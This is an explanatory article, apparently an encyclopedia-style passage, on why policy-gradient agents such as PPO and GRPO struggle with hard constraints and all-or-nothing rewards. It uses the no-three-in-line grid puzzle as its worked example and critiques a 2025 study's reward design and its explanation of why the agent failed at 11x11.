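# Hard geometric constraints and all-or-nothing rewards in policy-gradient training

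## Policy gradients, rewards and hard constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. Researchers use them on video games, simulated robots and language models. These methods have more trouble with hard constraints, which are conditions that invalidate a whole solution if it breaks them even once. In *Three Methods, One Problem*, Ramanathan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy-gradient agent to place points on a square grid with no three in a line. The agent succeeded on a 10×10 grid but failed on an 11×11 one. Ramanathan and colleagues suspected that the reward was part of the problem.

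### The no-three-in-line problem

The puzzle asks for the largest number of points that fit on an n×n grid with no three on a common straight line. Henry Dudeney set it for a chessboard more than a century ago. Lines of every slope count. On a 5×5 grid the points (0,0), (1,2) and (2,4) break the rule, though they share no row, column or diagonal. (Coordinates here start at 0, with the horizontal one first.)

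To test three points, write each as a row (x, y, 1) and take the determinant of the resulting 3×3 matrix. Its size is twice the area of the triangle between the points, so it is zero exactly when the triangle is flat. Multiplied out, the test becomes

$$(y_2-y_1)(x_3-x_1) = (y_3-y_1)(x_2-x_1).$$

For the three points above, both sides equal 4.

No arrangement can have more than 2n points, because the grid has n rows and a row with three points already breaks the rule. An arrangement that reaches 2n, a perfect configuration, must therefore have exactly two points in every row and, by the same count, in every column. On a 3×3 grid that means six points:

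```
valid        invalid
X X .        X . X
X . X        X X .
. X X        . X X
```

With (0,0) at the bottom left, the valid set is (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), and the invalid set is (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,1), (2,0), (2,2). Both have two points in every row and column. The second set is invalid only because (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) lie on the same diagonal, so both sides of the collinearity test equal −2 for those points.

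There are 84 ways to choose six cells out of nine, and only two are perfect, the valid one above and its mirror image. Neither uses the centre. Four lines run through the centre cell, and once it holds a point, each line has room for only one more, which caps the total at five. An agent that opens in the centre has therefore reached a dead end, a legal position from which it can no longer reach a perfect configuration.

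The constraint is global because a new point forms a line with every point already on the grid, and those lines can rule out cells at the far edge. A ban on occupied neighbours would be local, since a new point would affect only the cells around it. On an 11×11 grid, (0,0) and (1,1) together exclude nine more cells, the last of them at (10,10). Once 21 points are placed, they form 210 pairs, and the final point must lie on none of the 210 lines through those pairs.

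The number of forbidden triples also grows quickly with grid size. Ramanathan and colleagues say it grows on the order of n³, which is too low. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (Prellberg, 2026) gives an exact formula for the number, which grows like n⁴ log n. There are 8 forbidden triples on the 3×3 grid, 4,448 on 10×10 and 6,992 on 11×11, so the number rose by 57% at the step from 10×10 to 11×11, where the agent failed.

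It did not make the task impossible. Universität Bielefeld's *The No-Three-in-Line Problem*, a running list of records, lists perfect configurations for every n up to 74, and for 76 and 78. For very large grids, a counting argument suggests that the maximum eventually falls to about 1.81n points. Prellberg doubts the argument because a version that allows for rotational symmetry predicts almost no symmetric solutions, yet many exist. The best general construction guarantees only about 1.5n points, and Epoch AI's *The No-Three-in-Line Problem* lists beating that ratio as an unsolved problem.

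### The grid as a learning task

A reinforcement learning agent can only work on the puzzle if it is framed as a series of decisions. The state is the situation in which the agent acts, here an n×n table of zeros and ones that marks the occupied cells. An action is the choice of one of the n² cells. An episode is one complete run, which Ramanathan and colleagues start from an empty grid and end once 2n points have been placed, with or without violations. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A neural network with weights θ computes these probabilities.

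After each action the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The return from step t onwards adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The study uses γ = 0.99, so a bonus given for the 22nd point adds 81% of its value to the return of the first move.

### What the reward does to the policy

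Training tries to raise J, the expected return of the whole episode. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the standard estimate of its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

A policy-gradient update runs the policy and, for each action taken, finds the change in weights that would make that action more probable in that state. It then moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed. The gradient is taken only of the log-probability. The return multiplies this gradient, so it can lengthen, cancel or reverse the step, but it supplies no direction of its own and doesn't indicate which other action would have been better.

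Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four actions, each with probability 0.25. The agent picks the first and earns +1. The gradient with respect to the four raw scores behind those probabilities is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the update raises the first score and lowers the rest. A reward of +100 would make each entry a hundred times larger without changing the direction. A reward of 0 would leave the scores unchanged. A reward of −1 would flip the signs, lowering the first score and raising the other three equally, whether or not those actions were any good. This matters for constraints because a penalty for an illegal move makes that move less likely without singling out a legal one.

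Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the policy gradient has no term for the effect of a policy change on which states the agent reaches. The gradient can therefore be estimated from sampled episodes, without differentiating the rules of the environment. This is convenient for a collinearity check, whose yes-or-no answer has no useful derivative.

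The estimate is noisy, though. In the four-action case every action earns +1, so there is nothing to learn, yet each sample still pushes the chosen action up. The four possible pushes cancel only on average. Subtracting 1 from the reward removes them altogether. A quantity subtracted in this way is a baseline, and any function b(s) of the state will do, because the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

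$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. According to Brunskill (2026), in *Policy Gradient II*, the return the policy can expect from that state is a near-optimal baseline. Subtracting it from the observed return gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected. Sutton and colleagues judged a learned estimate of expected return essential for rapid learning; REINFORCE, an older method without one, learned much more slowly.

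### PPO and GRPO

Ramanathan and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Its inventors, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of experience, where the basic method takes one. Doing so naively tends to produce destructively large changes to the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

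$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],$$

where A is the estimated advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action with probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops improving below 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and an unrestricted one −0.39.

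PPO usually takes its advantages from a critic, a learned function V(s) that predicts the return from each state. The building block is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic had predicted. Given an accurate critic, a placement that ruins the grid causes a drop in V straight away, even if the reward for the finished configuration is many moves off. An inaccurate critic offers no such help.

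For a language model the critic is a costly extra, typically as large as the model itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

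Suppose one answer out of eight is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. *CriticSearch* (2025) makes explicit in its version of the formula that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. A sound opening step in a wrong answer is therefore penalized along with the rest. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Because the advantages depend on the group, practitioners often draw far more samples per prompt than they would with PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

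### Sparse, binary and delayed rewards

When Ramanathan and colleagues proposed remedies for their agent's failure, they wrote of "sparse binary rewards". The phrase joins two separate properties, and a third, delay, often comes along with them. A sparse reward is zero almost all of the time. A binary reward has two values, one for full success and one for everything else. A delayed reward arrives well after the actions that earned it. Each can occur without the others:

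- A prospector digs one hole a day. Nearly all are empty, but any gold pays by weight on the same day. This reward is sparse, and it is neither binary nor delayed.
- A player guesses coin tosses, earning 1 at once for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. This is binary, but about half the guesses pay and they pay immediately.
- A gardener sows one bed every day and harvests the bed sown sixty days earlier. Some crop comes in daily, in varying amounts, so the reward is only delayed.

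Whether a reward is sparse also depends on whether one counts by step or by episode. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) observes that language-model training typically assigns a reward only to the last token of an answer. Such a reward is sparse across steps but need not be sparse across episodes, because a graded score could give every answer a different non-zero reward.

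The purest all-or-nothing reward for the grid is 1 if the last point completes a perfect configuration and 0 otherwise. It is binary, and it is delayed for every move except the last. Whether it is sparse by episode depends on how often the policy succeeds. An agent that succeeds six times in ten gets a non-zero reward in most episodes, but on a larger grid where the same agent almost never succeeds, the same reward is very sparse.

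The distinction matters because fixing one property may not fix another. A good critic can help with delayed rewards by predicting early which positions tend to end well, but it cannot recover the information that a binary reward discards. Twenty-two points with a single violation earn the same 0 as twenty-two points scattered at random, and a critic trained only on zeros cannot rank them.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and averages

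No-three-in-line is a hard constraint: a single violation, one triple in a line, disqualifies the configuration however good the rest of it is. A soft constraint merely puts a price on violations, and an agent may find the price worth paying. Ramanathan and colleagues used the same rule in both forms. For their integer programming solver, a conventional optimiser, they wrote it as an inequality for every line $\ell$ that passes through three or more grid points,

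$$\sum_{(i,j)\in \ell} x_{i,j} \le 2,$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is 1 if the cell holds a point and 0 if it is empty. The solver accepts no solution that breaks one of these. Their PPO agent could place a third point on a line, take a reward of −10 and carry on. Success still meant zero violations, so the goal stayed hard while the training signal treated it as a price.

A limit on average violations requires the expected number per episode to be at most some figure d. A policy that produces nine clean grids for every one with a single violation averages 0.1, as does a policy that produces 99 clean grids for every one with ten violations. At d = 1, a policy that commits exactly one violation in every episode meets the limit but never produces a valid configuration. Only d = 0 matches the hard constraint, because violation counts cannot be negative.

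Schulman and colleagues describe a similar choice about the size of a policy update. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, capped the average change in the policy, although the theory behind it suggested a penalty. It used a cap because no single penalty coefficient worked well across problems, or even throughout one training run. Their evidence doesn't directly address broken constraints, but anyone who replaces a rule with a penalty also has to choose a coefficient.

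Hard constraints also leave little room for randomness. The softmax, which usually converts a network's scores into probabilities, gives every available action a nonzero probability. An agent that samples its moves therefore keeps some chance of an illegal one, unless something outside the network removes it. On the 11×11 grid, 20 of the 22 placements could complete a line, since the first two points cannot. If each of those 20 carried an independent 1% risk, 82% of episodes would finish without an illegal move, and at 5% risk, 36% would.

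## The no-three-in-line experiment

Ramanathan and colleagues compared three ways of finding perfect configurations: a conventional solver, a neural network that imitates good examples, and a reinforcement learning agent. They ran all three on an Apple M2 computer with 32 GB of memory. The agent's failure at 11×11 was one of several results they reported. They didn't vary its reward or network to find the cause, so any diagnosis has to start from how they built and trained it.

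### The agent and its training

On an 11×11 grid, the agent receives a flat list of 121 zeros and ones and picks one of the 121 cells. An action mask sets the probability of picking an occupied cell to zero before the agent samples an action. The mask doesn't exclude empty cells that would complete a line, so the agent has to learn to avoid those from the rewards.

The list passes through two hidden layers of 512 units each. The policy and the critic share these layers but have separate outputs. For an 11×11 grid, the network has about 390,000 weights. Nothing in the network reflects the geometry of the grid. The cells (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) are three entries in a list, and the agent can learn that they lie in a line only through penalties, as with the other 6,991 forbidden triples.

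Training ran for 10 million placements. An 11×11 episode takes 22 placements, so the agent completed about 450,000 episodes. Thirty copies of the grid ran in parallel, and together they supplied 61,440 placements for each round of updates, or about 163 rounds in total. The learning rate, which scales the changes to the weights, fell by a fifth after every million placements, from 0.0003 at the start to about 0.00004 in the last million. The paper reports one training budget and doesn't mention extending it for larger grids.

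Two other settings are relevant to the remedies they later proposed. The training objective included an entropy bonus, a small term that favours spread-out action probabilities, so it already mildly encouraged exploration. They also estimated each move's advantage by summing the critic's errors from that move onward, with a weight that is multiplied by 0.9405 at each step. Only 28% of the critic's error at the 22nd placement therefore counts towards the advantage of the first move.

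### The five reward values

The agent receives a reward after every placement:

- +1 if the new point completes no line
- −10 if it puts three points in a line
- −1 for trying to use an occupied cell
- +100 if it is the last of the 2n points and the grid has no violations
- +10 if it is the last of the 2n points and the grid has violations

The −1 should never occur, because the mask already rules out occupied cells. Ramanathan and colleagues made the penalty ten times as large as the ordinary reward so that the agent would prioritize the constraint over placing points quickly. But every agent places points equally quickly, because each episode takes exactly 2n placements. Even an agent that moves at random places 22 points on an 11×11 grid.

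The 22nd point of a perfect grid meets two conditions in the reward formula, because it completes no line (+1) and finishes the grid without violations (+100). The formula does not specify whether the agent receives both rewards or one replaces the other.

If the rewards are summed, a perfect episode returns 22 + 100 = 122. If the first 21 points are valid but leave no legal cell for the 22nd, the agent must still place a point and violate the constraint, so the episode returns 21 − 10 + 10 = 21.

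Now suppose only one reward case can apply at each step. If it were the first matching line of the list, the last point of a perfect grid would earn +1 and the agent would never receive the +100. The finishing rewards must therefore take priority. A perfect episode then returns 21 + 100 = 121, and the episode with the forced violation returns 21 + 10 = 31, because the +10 replaces the −10.

| 11×11 episode | Rewards add up | Finishing reward replaces the others |
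|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 122 | 121 |
| 21 valid points, then a forced violation | 21 | 31 |
| Difference | 101 | 90 |

Discounting at 0.99 per step doesn't change the comparison much. Counted from the first move, the perfect episode returns about 100.8 and the flawed one 19.0 if the rewards are added together, or 100.0 and 27.1 if they aren't. The paper's formula fits both readings, so only the agent's code, which the authors link to, can show which one they used in training. On either reading, a perfect grid earns several times the return of a grid with one flaw, but the flawed grid's return is still clearly positive.

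Episodes continue after a violation "to allow recovery from mistakes", but the agent has no way to remove a point. Once three points are in a line, it can no longer earn the +100 and can at best avoid further violations. Continuing still helps training by giving the agent practice on crowded grids that it would otherwise rarely reach.

### Results

The agent found perfect configurations at 5×5, 8×8 and 10×10. At 11×11, the largest size tested, it placed 22 points with one violation. A dash in the table means no result was reported for that size.

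| Grid | Perfect configuration | Integer programming | PatternBoost | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8×8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10×10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11×11 | 22 | – | – | 22, one violation |
| 12×12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
| 14×14 | 28 | 28 | 28 | – |
| 15×15 | 30 | 30 | 29 | – |
| 19×19 | 38 | 38 | – | – |

The agent's failed grid came close to success, with only one triple of points in a line. Placing 22 points at random on an 11×11 grid would produce an average of about 37 such triples, because each of the 6,992 forbidden triples of cells would be fully occupied with probability 1,540/287,980, or about 0.5%. Training had therefore taught the agent most of what it needed.

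Removing the offending point leaves 21 valid points, one short of the maximum. PatternBoost's best 15×15 grid was also one point short. Ramanathan and colleagues nevertheless describe PatternBoost's result as graceful degradation and contrast it with catastrophic failure. Much of that contrast comes from the two tasks' different stopping rules. PatternBoost stops when no legal cell is left, whereas the PPO agent must keep placing points until it reaches 2n.

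The paper also reports that the agent's performance degraded by 42% at 11×11 but doesn't explain the figure. It can't refer to the number of points, which rose from 20 to 22. It doesn't fit the success rate either if the agent never solved the larger grid, because that would be a drop of 100%. It may refer to the "composite score" used to choose the best version of the agent. The paper describes this score as a balance of points placed, efficiency and constraint satisfaction but gives no formula, so readers can't check it.

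They evaluated the agent on 20 episodes after each million placements. How informative those episodes are depends on how the agent chose its moves, which they don't specify. Every episode starts from the same empty grid and nothing in the environment is random, so an agent that always took its most probable action would produce the same grid 20 times. If it sampled its moves instead, an agent with a 14% success rate would still fail all 20 episodes about one time in twenty.

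That uncertainty matters because one perfect grid is enough to solve the puzzle. An agent that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would have found about 450 perfect grids over a training run of this length, and could still have failed every evaluation. The results table lists the best configuration found for each size, but not how often the agent found it. For 10×10, the paper says that the agent succeeds "consistently", without giving a percentage.

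### The two comparison methods

The integer programming solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards any that provably can't beat the best answer found so far. Ramanathan and colleagues counted 5,524 line inequalities for it to satisfy at 19×19, the largest size they solved, and 6,778 at 20×20.

Conventional search has solved grids larger than 19×19. Prellberg, a co-author of the study, separately solved every size up to 60×60 by requiring exactly two points in each row and looking only for symmetric configurations. The 60×60 configuration is unchanged by a quarter-turn, so the search had to place only 30 points to determine all 120. The PPO agent worked without these restrictions. AI has also solved larger grids than the PPO agent did. Universität Bielefeld credits Jacob Davies with using ChatGPT 5.6 Sol in July 2026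 to construct 619 new perfect configurations on grids between 21×21 and 57×57.

PatternBoost (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the more informative comparison because it also learns. It alternates two phases. A simple search produces many constructions, then a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) learns to imitate the best of them, and its output becomes the starting point for the next round of search. In the paper's introductory example, the aim was to draw as many edges as possible between 20 vertices without forming a triangle. Search alone reached 99 edges in two of 40,000 attempts and never reached the maximum of 100. After one round of training, search from the transformer's 37,000 usable proposals reached 100 edges 46 times. Without the search phase, the method reached at most 48 edges after fifty rounds.

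The search phase in the no-three-in-line study was greedy, placing each point where it would leave the most cells available. The study began with 20,000 grids built this way. In each of 20 generations, the transformer proposed 20,000 more, the greedy search completed them, and the best 20,000 overall became the next training set. The total of 420,000 grids is close to the roughly 450,000 that the PPO agent filled at 11×11. The transformer was smaller than the PPO agent's network, with a little over 200,000 weights by the dimensions given.

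So neither the number of grids nor the size of the network obviously explains why PatternBoost got further. But its search code kept track of forbidden cells, so the finished grids were valid whether or not the transformer had learned the rule. Every training example also appeared in all eight rotated and reflected versions. The PPO agent had to learn legality from penalties, without one-move lookahead or any use of symmetry. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the reward.

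### Why "sparse binary rewards" is the wrong description

In Ramanathan and colleagues' experiment, the agent receives a non-zero reward at every placement, including +1 for a valid placement and an immediate 10-point penalty for a violation. This reward is neither sparse nor binary, so the phrase "sparse binary rewards" doesn't fit it. They describe it in their methods section as "sparse rewards and dense penalties", which is closer, although the +1 is just as dense as the penalty.

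The reward also ranks failed episodes by their number of violating placements. If an episode's return is the sum of its rewards, an 11×11 episode with v ≥ 1 violating placements returns 32 − 11v. The last column gives the all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

| Violating placements | Return under the study's reward | Return under an all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
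| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −78 | 0 |

The agent's success on smaller grids is further evidence that it learned from the graded part. An 8×8 grid has 380 perfect configurations, according to Universität Bielefeld's *Number of Solutions of the No_Three_in_Line Problem on Small Grids*. There are about 490 trillion ways to place 16 points on it, so an agent moving at random would need over a trillion episodes, on average, to find a perfect one. The whole training run allowed at most 625,000 episodes, so something other than the +100 must have led the agent to its first perfect configurations.

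Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeat the sparse-reward diagnosis in *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry*. They cite the PPO result and argue that one collinear placement invalidates the whole configuration, which creates a "validity cliff" for methods that follow a gradient. The table above does show a cliff, from 122 to 21, but below it the return keeps falling with each extra violation, so an agent can still improve by going from ten violations to nine. The diagnosis would fit an agent trained only on whether the final configuration is valid, but this agent wasn't trained that way.

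The paper's explanation that the signal was too rare fits one component of the reward, the +100, which is all-or-nothing and makes up 82% of a perfect episode's return. The explanation may well be right for the last step, from one violation to none.

The dense rewards also don't reflect whether a perfect configuration is still possible after a placement, because they depend only on whether the placement is legal. On the 3×3 grid, an opening move in the centre earns the same +1 as any other, even though it rules out a perfect configuration. The agent can add four more valid points, but the sixth point must complete a line, so the episode returns 5, compared with 106 for a perfect one.

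Larger grids allow much worse traps. MathWorld's *No Three in a Line Problem* gives ten as the size of the smallest valid set that blocks every other cell of an 11×11 grid. An agent that built such a set would receive +1 ten times in a row and then have to commit twelve violations, for a return of 10 − 120 + 10 = −100. Each penalty would come promptly after its violation but long after the moves that made it unavoidable. An accurate critic can ease the problem caused by this delay, but extra rewards for legal moves can't.

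### Rival explanations for the failure at 11×11

The paper attributes the failure to the network's difficulty tracking constraints across the whole grid once there are more than about 20 points. It notes that the violation fell in a crowded region where many lines cross. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one grid size and one published failure.

The abrupt drop in success between 10×10 and 11×11 grids is puzzling. Suppose every placement after the second carries the same independent risk of a violation. An agent that succeeds in 95% of 10×10 episodes has a risk of about 0.3% per placement. For its success rate to fall below 5% at 11×11, that risk would have to rise to about 14%, nearly fifty times higher. It's hard to see why adding one row and column would raise the risk that much for an agent that had learned the general rule.

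Memorisation would more easily explain why the agent succeeds at 10×10 but fails at 11×11. Because every episode starts from the same empty grid, an agent can solve the 10×10 grid by learning one set of 20 cells, without learning anything general about lines. At 11×11 it may have settled on a set of 22 cells with one violation. Repairing that grid could mean moving several points at once, and any single change might add violations and lower the return, so the agent would keep producing the same flawed grid. If so, the problem is exploration. Counting the different grids the agent produced late in training could test this, but the paper doesn't report that count.

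Other explanations remain open as well:

- The balance of the rewards may be wrong. A larger penalty or a smaller bonus might have worked, and the authors tried only one set of values.
- The mask may be too permissive. It left the agent to learn legality by trial and error, when the environment could have blocked every cell that completes a line. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking such cells led to significantly larger configurations, though in a tree search and not in PPO.
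- The network may be poorly suited to geometry. The authors themselves list better attention mechanisms and networks with several branches as things they had no computing power to investigate.
- The critic may have interfered with the policy, since the two share their layers. With returns above 100, a critic that is off by 50 adds 1,250 to the training loss, while the entropy bonus is never larger than about 0.05. Correcting the critic may have dominated the changes to the shared weights.
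- Training may have been too short. The number of forbidden triples rose by more than half from 10×10 to 11×11, and the authors write that the agent was improving over training.
- The run may have been unlucky. The authors report no repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

*Four Methods, One Problem*, a follow-up by the same group (Ramanathan, Prellberg and colleagues), shows how much luck can matter on this puzzle. It added a method that makes the puzzle continuous and lowers an energy by gradient descent. The method failed in all ten runs of a sweep at 17×17, where they could reproduce a success with only one seed, but it succeeded in nine of ten runs at 18×18. If they had stopped after a single run at 17×17, they would probably have reported a size limit that the method doesn't have. PPO may behave differently, but one failure at 11×11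 doesn't show whether it would also fail at 12×12.

### The remedies the authors proposed

Ramanathan and colleagues briefly suggest that the agent "may benefit" from more sophisticated reward shaping (extra reward terms that guide learning), and from intrinsic motivation and exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. They tested none of these changes to the reward. They also ran no ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component at a time, so they have no evidence that the reward caused the failure.

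The remedies also address different problems. A bonus for unfamiliar grids could help an agent that keeps returning to the same near miss. Shaping could help with dead ends if the extra reward depended on how many cells were still open, the quantity PatternBoost's greedy search already used. Neither would help much if the network can't represent the constraint.

In their discussion, the authors also suggest changes that leave the reward alone, such as training the agent on small grids before larger ones or having it learn from good examples before reinforcement learning begins. They had tried neither. In the follow-up, they pursued another of their suggestions, energy minimisation, which reached 18×18 in some runs. The PPO result was unchanged, with perfect solutions at 10×10 and violations at 11×11.

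## Why an all-or-nothing reward gives little signal

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a perfect configuration and 0 for anything else. Ramanathan and colleagues suspected that this kind of reward caused the failure at 11×11, although only the +100 in their reward is all-or-nothing. How much an agent can learn from such a reward depends mostly on the success probability p, the chance that an episode under the current policy earns the 1.

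### The gradient shrinks with p

With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is p·1 + (1−p)·0 = p, so raising J means raising p. In the policy-gradient formula every failed episode has a return of 0 and drops out. Ignoring the discount, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta p = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\ \Big|\ \text{success}\right].$$

When success is rare, the factor p makes the gradient small. At p = 0.001, the gradient is a thousandth of the expectation, which averages only over successful episodes and need not be small itself.

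The agent also has to estimate this gradient from episodes, and the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. At p = 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no success in 1,000 episodes. Until the first success, the basic estimate is exactly zero (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*).

Scoring failures as −1 and successes as 0 doesn't solve this problem, because subtracting 1 from every episode's reward only adds a baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Each failed episode now makes the actions taken in it less likely, but when nearly all episodes fail, these updates nearly cancel.

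For a single decision with one right action, the softmax gives a simple formula. If z is the score of the right action, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p).$$

The gradient, p(1−p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero at both ends. A small gradient is harmless near p = 1, because there is little left to learn, but near p = 0 the policy is almost always wrong and gets almost no signal to correct it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) shows that, with many states, the gradient for an action's score is proportional to how often the policy reaches the state, times the action's probability, times its advantage. Here the advantage of the right action is 1−p. In a long episode the first factor also shrinks, because a poor policy rarely reaches the last states on the way to success.

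With two actions and an exact gradient, p grows at rate 2p²(1−p)². One factor of p(1−p) comes from the small gradient, and the other arises because a change in score barely moves a probability near zero. The table shows how long p takes to reach 0.5, measured in updates times the learning rate.

| Starting p | Maximising p | Maximising log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
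| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the objective in the last column. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the troublesome factor cancels. A series connects the two objectives:

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

Here (1−p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The other terms add little when p is near 1, but at p = 0.001 they make the gradient a thousand times larger.

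The rescaling still works only if at least one sampled answer succeeds. *ANCORA* (2026) gives the expected estimate from N sampled answers as the gradient of log p multiplied by 1−(1−p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one succeeds. When p is far below 1/N, that chance is about Np, so the expected estimate again includes a factor of p.

On a single puzzle, dividing by p is also much like raising the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser Ramanathan and colleagues used, already has some of this effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Dividing by p matters more when a model trains on many problems at once because, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare.

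### GRPO groups with nothing to compare

Because a GRPO group contributes no gradient when all its answers earn the same reward, only groups with both successes and failures are useful. The chance of such a mixed group is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Success probability p | Mixed groups, N = 8 | Mixed groups, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.18 | 80% | nearly 100% |
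| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

The 0.18 is roughly the base model's solve rate in PyGeoX, which gives language models geometry problems. At that rate, four groups in five are useful. At p = 0.001, about 124 groups in 125 contribute nothing, and a group would need 693 samples to have a 50% chance of containing both successes and failures.

GRPO's normalisation amplifies rare successes, so a single right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65. *ANCORA* divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, which raises that advantage to 7. Neither adjustment makes groups with both right and wrong answers more common.

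PPO has no groups, but its critic leads to much the same problem. A critic trained only on zero rewards learns to predict zero everywhere, so a batch of failures produces advantages close to zero.

### The odds of a random success

An untrained agent that picks empty cells uniformly is equally likely to end up with any set of 2n cells. Its probability of success is therefore the number of perfect configurations divided by the number of possible sets of 2n cells. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the exact counts of these configurations in its entry *No-3-in-line problem on n X n grid*.

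| Grid | Sets of 2n cells | Perfect configurations | Chance of a random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 380 | 1 in 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 9×9 | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 368 | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10×10 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,135 | 1 in 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 11×11 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1,120 | 1 in 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 12×12 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4,348 | 1 in 3.1 × 10²³ |

*Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (Kudriashov, 2026) reproduced these counts from a database of solutions. Exact counts matter here because the counting argument that predicts a maximum of about 1.81n points for very large grids would give about 13 million perfect configurations at 10×10, more than 11,000 times too many.

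The number of perfect configurations fell slightly between 10×10 and 11×11, while the number of candidate sets rose 1,440-fold. The odds that a random candidate set is perfect therefore worsened by a factor of about 1,460, compared with 380 from 9×9 to 10×10 and 450 from 11×11 to 12×12. By this measure, Ramanathan and colleagues' agent failed at an unusually large jump in difficulty. In the roughly 450,000 episodes of its 11×11 run, uniform random guessing would have had less than one chance in a quadrillion of finding a perfect grid.

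### Why uniform guessing is too pessimistic

A trained agent doesn't guess uniformly, and even a little structure changes the odds enormously. Suppose an agent has learned only that every row and every column needs exactly two points, and chooses at random among the grids that satisfy this. The number of such grids, $B_n$, follows the recurrence

$$B_n = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\Big(2B_{n-1} + (n-1)B_{n-2}\Big),$$

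starting from B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. It gives 6 grids at 3×3, two of them perfect, about 1.4 × 10¹² at 10×10 and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ at 11×11. The agent would succeed about once in 1.2 billion attempts at 10×10 and once in 140 billion at 11×11. Those odds are still hopeless for a run of half a million episodes, but this one rule has improved them by a factor of 390 million at 10×10 and nearly 5 billion at 11×11.

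Allowing only legal placements also helps. Kudriashov ran random searches that placed each point on a cell where it completed no line. On an 8×8 grid, they reached the full 16 points 84 times. Blind guessing would need over a trillion attempts to do so once. But this restriction alone doesn't scale well. The share of searches that reached nine-tenths of the maximum fell from 2.9% at 10×10 (18 points) to 0.08% at 15×15 and about 0.001% at 20×20.

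A learned policy can also do much better than random play among legal cells, because it can concentrate its probability on a few grids. An agent that has memorised one perfect 10×10 configuration has a p close to 1, no matter how many other sets of 20 cells exist. The table of odds describes the start of training under a pure 0/1 reward and is a poor guide to the odds for an agent that has already learned from penalties to avoid most lines.

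### Compounding errors

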